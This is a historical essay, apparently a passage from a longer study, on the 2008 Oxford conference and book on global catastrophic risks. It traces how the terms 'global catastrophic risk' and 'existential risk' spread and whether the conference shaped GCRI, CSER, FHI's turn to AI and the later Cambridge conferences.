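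Baum complained that some chapters were more authoritative than others and that several had missing references. He thought the book's worst gaps were biodiversity among the risks and the systematic use of expert opinion among the methods. The conference did a little to fill both. Christopher Wills lectured on how forests recover their diversity after a catastrophe and how losing a little of it harms the species that remain, and the survey was at least a crude attempt to collect opinions. Baum also wanted a sequel on what to do about the risks, partly to keep the book's "vibrant community" together.

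This is good evidence that a knowledgeable outsider recognised a category in 2009, but weaker evidence that the book created one, since Baum was already interested and strongly agreed with the book's message.

Beard and Torres object to sorting risks by their main cause, as the volume does. They argue that this encourages researchers to trace a single path from a trigger to a disaster and then look for a way to block it. That works only if there are few such paths. Disaster researchers separate the hazard, such as an eruption, from the vulnerability, such as a food system that can't cope with failed harvests, and from the exposure that connects them, in this case the loss of sunlight. A fragile society might collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive, and a list of large shocks would not show this.

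The volume covers vulnerability and interactions between risks more than its table of contents suggests. Hanson's chapter described how a moderate shock can turn into social collapse. For example, a judge whose life is in danger takes a bribe, theft becomes safer, and people stop investing in things that others might steal. Rampino's grain stockpile reduces vulnerability to volcanic eruptions without preventing them. Caplan noted that totalitarian governments may overlook other dangers because people are afraid to report bad news. The policy workshop also made a recommendation about several catastrophes striking at once.

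Still, these were mostly remarks within chapters on particular dangers, and the volume has no general account of how risks combine. The habit of treating risks separately lasted, and Jehn and colleagues find its clearest expression in Ord's *The Precipice*, published twelve years later. Baum had called the three headings helpful in his review, but they report that by 2023 he was challenging the idea of a "natural" catastrophic risk. The two sides have since moved closer, and Beard and Sandberg both co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025).

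### From large disasters to a lost future

Bostrom soon narrowed the focus to existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013), he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. His first footnote cites the conference survey's 19%, with the caveat that the respondents might not represent the wider expert community. That figure covers only extinction, which is one part of existential risk. The other figure in the footnote is the 0.1% annual chance of extinction that the British government's Stern Review assumed when discounting the future costs of climate change, or about 9.5% over a century. An informal poll and a modelling assumption are weak support for describing the 10–20% range as typical.

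The article revises the grid, renaming "intensity" as "severity" and "terminal" as "crushing", with much the same meaning. The important change is an extra row. In 2008 the widest ordinary scope was "trans-generational", which covered all the generations that could come to exist. In the later grid, "trans-generational" means numerous generations, and a new category, "pan-generational", means all or almost all of them. This separates a dark age that lasts five centuries from one that never ends. Existential risks are those that are both crushing and pan-generational.

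The reason for caring so much about this difference comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the last one ends history. Bostrom put numbers on the loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds

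10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. From this he derived a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a disaster that kills 10 million people matters little unless it also affects humanity's long-term prospects.

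Many people reject the reasoning. It implies that a minute reduction in risk outweighs saving huge numbers of living people, and Beard and Torres point out that one can treat this conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises. Critics also deny that people who may never exist have the same claim on us as those who already do. Bostrom conceded that maxipok is not an absolute principle, and gave reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that don't depend on counting future lives. For example, people may have a duty to pass on what they inherited. And if we are unsure what is ultimately valuable, we should keep our options open, which an existential catastrophe would prevent.

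Very little of this came from the 2008 volume. Bostrom's 2002 article already contained maxipok, the notion of existential risk and a smaller grid. The four classes of existential risk also come from that article's bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, though Bostrom renamed them and replaced references to posthumans with "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology achievable. The work around the conference supplied the survey figure, the argument of *Probing the Improbable* and a passage from Yudkowsky's chapter on bias. In a later footnote, Bostrom lists the volume among books that cover global catastrophic risks broadly, not only existential ones.

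In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately chose the broader category of global catastrophic risk as a foundation, partly in the hope of stimulating work on existential risk. Four years later, Bostrom saw that category as a possible distraction and warned that new research money might go mainly to global catastrophic risks that carried little or no existential risk.

### How the terms spread

If the conference and book founded a field, it was still tiny four years later. In August 2012, Bostrom counted papers on various subjects in the Scopus database. Citing his work, Beard and Torres observe that scholars had published far more about dung beetles than about human extinction.

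The fullest count is by Jehn and colleagues, who searched the OpenAlex database in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", before removing irrelevant ones. Growth between 2010 and 2023 was roughly 23% a year. They counted the two terms together, so the totals don't show how far each one spread. "Existential risk" also appears in unrelated work, including papers about illness, and some of the documents left after the irrelevant ones were removed mention the subject only in passing.

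The documents' citations are more informative. Jehn and colleagues found that work on particular subjects mostly still cites the foundational texts, probably for their definitions. Those texts directly inspired research on feeding people after a global disaster, which began to appear as a distinct group in 2015. One would expect this use if the early authors had created a working category. But it doesn't separate the influence of the 2008 volume from that of the 2002 article, and it provides no evidence that the conference had an influence.

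The definition of a global catastrophic risk has stayed broadly the same. In their 2025 review, Jehn and colleagues describe it as the risk of a significant fraction of humanity dying or of a significant global loss of well-being. Existential risk remains the narrower term, covering extinction and disasters of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse. Both terms now compete with other framings, including systemic risk, tipping points and "polycrisis".

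The broader term has also proved useful to people who don't share Bostrom's ethics, since researchers can study a disaster that might kill 10 million people without taking a view on the value of 10¹⁶ future lives. Beard and Torres say that some of the newer researchers fall back on the term because they have no agreed definition of existential risk, and the first definition they quote is the one from the 2008 volume. Environmental science uses the term too. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* describes the latest in a series called the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report*, which includes a section on ecological collapse, close to the subject Baum thought the original book most lacked.

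## Did the people who met there build the later institutions?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, opened in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge opened in 2012. Both study the whole range of global catastrophic risks. None of their five founders gave a lecture at the conference. If the conference helped to build these institutes, it did so through other people, many of whom had known each other for years.

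### Who already knew whom

At least 20 of the 24 lecturers had some earlier tie to the organisers.

| Earlier tie | Lecturers |
|---|---|
| FHI staff and associates | Hanson, Hillerbrand, Ord, Sandberg, Taylor |
| Transhumanist and emerging-technology groups | Hughes, Phoenix, Treder |
| Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky |
| Other bodies connected with the Martin School | Potter, Rayner, Tickell |
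| Other specialists who wrote for the 2008 volume | Ackerman, Adams, Cirincione, Dar, Frame, Napier, Nouri, Wills |
| None known | Mangano, Morrison, Oxford, Wiener |

The closest ties were among people interested in future technology. Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and in his post about the conference he claimed Bostrom as one of its own and called Ćirković and Treder IEET fellows. Treder and Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology together. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which FHI helped to start. According to Sandberg, LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, grew out of that blog.

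The Martin School ties were looser. Rayner's institute and FHI both belonged to the school, and Tickell's programme was part of Rayner's institute. Potter's centre in California was affiliated with the school, according to Tickell's record of the policy workshop.

Yudkowsky was the only lecturer from the Singularity Institute and its only representative among the 28 people at the workshop. Some of his colleagues may have been in the conference audience, but nobody can check without an attendance list.

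The conference could have made the most difference to the specialists. Eight of them had written for the book, but contributors can work with an editor entirely by email and never deal with each other. An expert on comets and an expert on terrorism may well have met for the first time in Oxford. Five of the eight stayed for the workshop on the Monday.

Two specialists later became advisers to the new institutes: Gary Ackerman, who had lectured on nuclear terrorism, at GCRI, and Jonathan Wiener at CSER. CSER also lists Wiener as a speaker at a later meeting on catastrophic risk, where his subject was the "tragedy of uncommons", as it had been in Oxford. He had not written for the 2008 volume, so the conference more plausibly led to his involvement than the book did, though he was already working on rare catastrophes when FHI invited him. Most of the other specialists came from established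 fields such as astronomy, virology and arms control, where they could keep studying the same dangers without joining a new field.

### The immediate sequels

Nine days after the conference ended, Hughes announced a follow-up. IEET, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation held it on 14 November 2008 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The Lifeboat Foundation's advance notice listed six speakers: Bostrom, Hughes, Potter, Treder, Yudkowsky and the futurist Jamais Cascio. All but Cascio had been at the Oxford conference. The foundation also urged people to order the 2008 volume and look through it beforehand. Sandberg gave the opening keynote, according to IEET.

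This is the conference's most direct recorded consequence, but it mostly reunited people who already worked together. Potter was the only advertised speaker who specialised in a single established risk. A larger futurist gathering followed in the same building that weekend, and its sponsors included the World Transhumanist Association and the Singularity Institute. Anyone who attended both events in Mountain View would have encountered catastrophic risk as a transhumanist subject rather than one that belonged equally to astronomers and virologists.

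Insurance work connected researchers with people outside that circle. Peter Taylor, working with FHI's programme on catastrophic risk, started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific expertise to insurers and other financial firms. Sandberg places this in the institute's early years without giving a date, so the network may be older than the conference. FHI later worked with the insurer Amlin, which paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Amlin was worried that insurers all relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models. If a model was wrong, many companies would make the same mistake at once, much as banks had before the financial crisis. The project produced a scoring system for this danger in 2015.

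Taylor had lectured in Oxford on the limits of the same kind of model, but Sandberg doesn't connect the lecture to the Amlin project. He says that Amlin brought the problem to FHI, that the work was not a natural fit, and that another Oxford collaboration eventually took it over. Insurers did not become a major part of the field either. Seth Baum of GCRI tried to persuade people in the industry to cover global catastrophes and concluded that it couldn't be done.

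### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Baum founded GCRI with Tony Barrett. According to GCRI's website, they met at a different conference, held by the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional society for people who study risk. In a question-and-answer session with effective altruists, Baum (2015) said that the institute "comes from the world of risk analysis". He described FHI as more philosophical and said the two institutes loosely divided the work, with FHI developing fundamental theory and GCRI applying it.

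Baum had also come to the subject independently. He kept a blog called *Felicifia* in 2006 and 2007 as part of an online community of utilitarians. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists a prize-winning essay from 2007 on the ethics and economics of climate change, and research posts in ethics and climate risk at Pennsylvania State University in 2008. Someone with those interests was likely to find the literature on human extinction eventually.

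It is not known whether Baum attended the conference, but he was not on the programme or at the workshop. He reviewed the book while at Penn State, and two years later his institute, GCRI, took its name from the same term, "global catastrophic risk". But GCRI used the term differently, and Baum had to explain to the effective altruists that his institute concentrated on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what Bostrom calls existential risk.

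Ackerman is the best-documented personal link with the conference. In March 2015 Baum called him a new affiliate helping with biosecurity, and he later advised GCRI on its dealings with the American government, among other things. In 2022 he also co-wrote a chapter with Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville on what people who work on AI can learn from other global risks. He joined about four years after GCRI opened, so his involvement can't explain its founding.

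The money came from elsewhere too. Baum's list of major grants begins in 2011–12 with $8,400 from a donor called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. Between 2013 and 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security gave four grants worth $185,000 in total, three of them for work on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. Even so, in early 2015 Baum was the only full-time member of staff and the institute had no office. Two risk analysts had started it with little help, and Oxford probably contributed mainly vocabulary.

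### The Cambridge centre

CSER began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, was going to a conference dinner in 2011, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. He shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalls that he had heard the argument that AI might be dangerous but had never met anyone who took it so seriously, let alone someone with such a practical background in software.

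Price already knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had been warning about biotechnology for years. Price decided he could act as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. The three then set up the centre. Price's essay does not mention FHI or the Oxford conference. Tallinn was already spending much of his time on AI risk when Price met him, and the essay does not explain how he became interested in it.

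Rees had the longest history with the subject. He campaigned against nuclear weapons as a student and took part in the Pugwash conferences in the 1980s, according to CSER (2021). He had also long pressed Cambridge to do more on large questions of policy. He wrote the foreword to the 2008 volume, so he knew of Bostrom's project and was willing to support it publicly. Writing the foreword may have made him more willing to say yes to Price, but he already took the subject seriously, having published *Our Final Century* in 2003.

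FHI gave more practical help through its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Sandberg calls him instrumental in making CSER real, and he became its founding executive director. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) lists him as working for both FHI and CSER, and in it Baum describes the founders as using their influence and the Cambridge name to attract people and attention. The work was demanding because the centre took years to get going. In March 2015 Baum was still expecting its first postdoctoral researchers to arrive later that year. Ó hÉigeartaigh's administrative experience and knowledge of the field must have saved the founders a lot of trouble.

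Ó hÉigeartaigh's role is good evidence that FHI helped to build CSER, but not that the 2008 conference did. He does not appear among the lecturers or workshop participants. FHI could have lent an administrator even if it had never held the conference, as long as it had survived and kept working on existential risk.

Beard and Torres say that the effective altruism movement also helped to found CSER, but they don't say who gave what. The available figures are from much later. By June 2022 the centre had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, has used the same fund to give money to GCRI, so it is hard to separate the movement's support from his. Price explains the founding through three individuals and the connections between them, without relying on the movement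 or the conference.

Tallinn said in 2021 that the field had faced problems with funding, talent and reputation in 2011. Academics needed all three before they would bet their careers on it. To Tallinn, a sympathetic newcomer, the field still lacked reputation three years after the conference, although the conference's respected speakers and a book from Oxford University Press should have helped. He thought that a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its name had made a real difference.

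### FHI turns to AI

While others were setting up institutes to cover every risk, the organisers of the 2008 conference were becoming more interested in AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The problem of controlling a machine that could improve itself was much deeper than he had expected, and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to a wide audience.

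In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind had just started. FHI held a second AI conference in December 2012 and another in September 2013, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

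Sandberg attributes this change to what Bostrom found while writing and to the declining importance of the institute's work on human enhancement. He doesn't credit the conference. Yudkowsky's lecture and the survey, in which AI shared the highest median estimate for extinction, could have contributed over the long term. The timing is consistent with this, and a book on existential risk was a natural next project for the editor of the 2008 volume. But Bostrom had already warned in his 2002 article that a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal might destroy humanity, and he had known Yudkowsky for years.

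The turn to AI did produce an institution that came directly out of FHI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage the technology. The programme became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre. It grew out of the work that followed *Superintelligence*, and Dafoe was not among the lecturers or workshop participants in 2008.

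FHI still worked on other risks. It later had a biosafety team, and Ord's *The Precipice* covered the whole range of existential risks. But FHI's conferences from 2011 to 2013 were on AI, which left room for someone else to bring together people who studied different dangers.

### The Cambridge conferences

CSER filled that gap with the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a collection of papers that came mostly from the first of these meetings. It takes its definition of a global catastrophic risk from the 2008 volume, and its aims would have suited the Oxford programme. Separate groups of researchers already studied particular dangers, disaster response and risk communication, and the organisers wanted to connect them. The continued need for this suggests that the connections made in 2008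 were limited.

Several Cambridge papers go beyond the single disasters that most Oxford lectures covered. Liu, Lauta and Maas write about "boring apocalypses", in which several slow, connected problems cause a collapse without any spectacular event. Kareiva and Carranza worry most about ecosystems, because nobody understands well how stresses on them reinforce each other.

In one paper, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan recommended a cross-party group in the British Parliament to represent future generations, and they soon launched it themselves, in January 2018. The 2008 policy workshop had produced recommendations for the government but no group to pursue them.

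By September 2024, the field no longer depended on the people who had met in Oxford. The programme for CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), held that month, lists 25 talks over two days, on subjects such as flooding in the Himalayas, food supplies after a nuclear war and the spread of AI in poorer countries. The session chairs included officials from the United Nations and the African Union's development agency. Sandberg was the only 2008 lecturer on the programme, listed for a panel on the field's recent history.

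Cambridge has therefore taken over the Oxford conference's role, and has filled it more than once. Its meetings are a separate series with different funders, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for much of the first one. Nearly all the speakers in 2024 were new.

### The institutes in 2026

At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, but its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy were poor. Sandberg says that one administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after everyone had approved it. The faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and many researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April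 2024. This is the institute's account, and the faculty may well see it differently. By that September, Sandberg had moved to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, part of the Institute for Futures Studies.

Both of the later institutes, GCRI and CSER, still exist. Baum still runs GCRI, and says in *Bio* that in 2026 he is researching ways to reduce catastrophic risk while strengthening democracy in the United States. GCRI's advising programme has supported more than 300 students and professionals over seven years. CSER had a new director, Matthew Connelly, by the time of the 2024 conference. Baum has sat on CSER's advisory board since 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised GCRI, so the two institutes now have closer ties with each other than either is known to have had with the 2008 conference.
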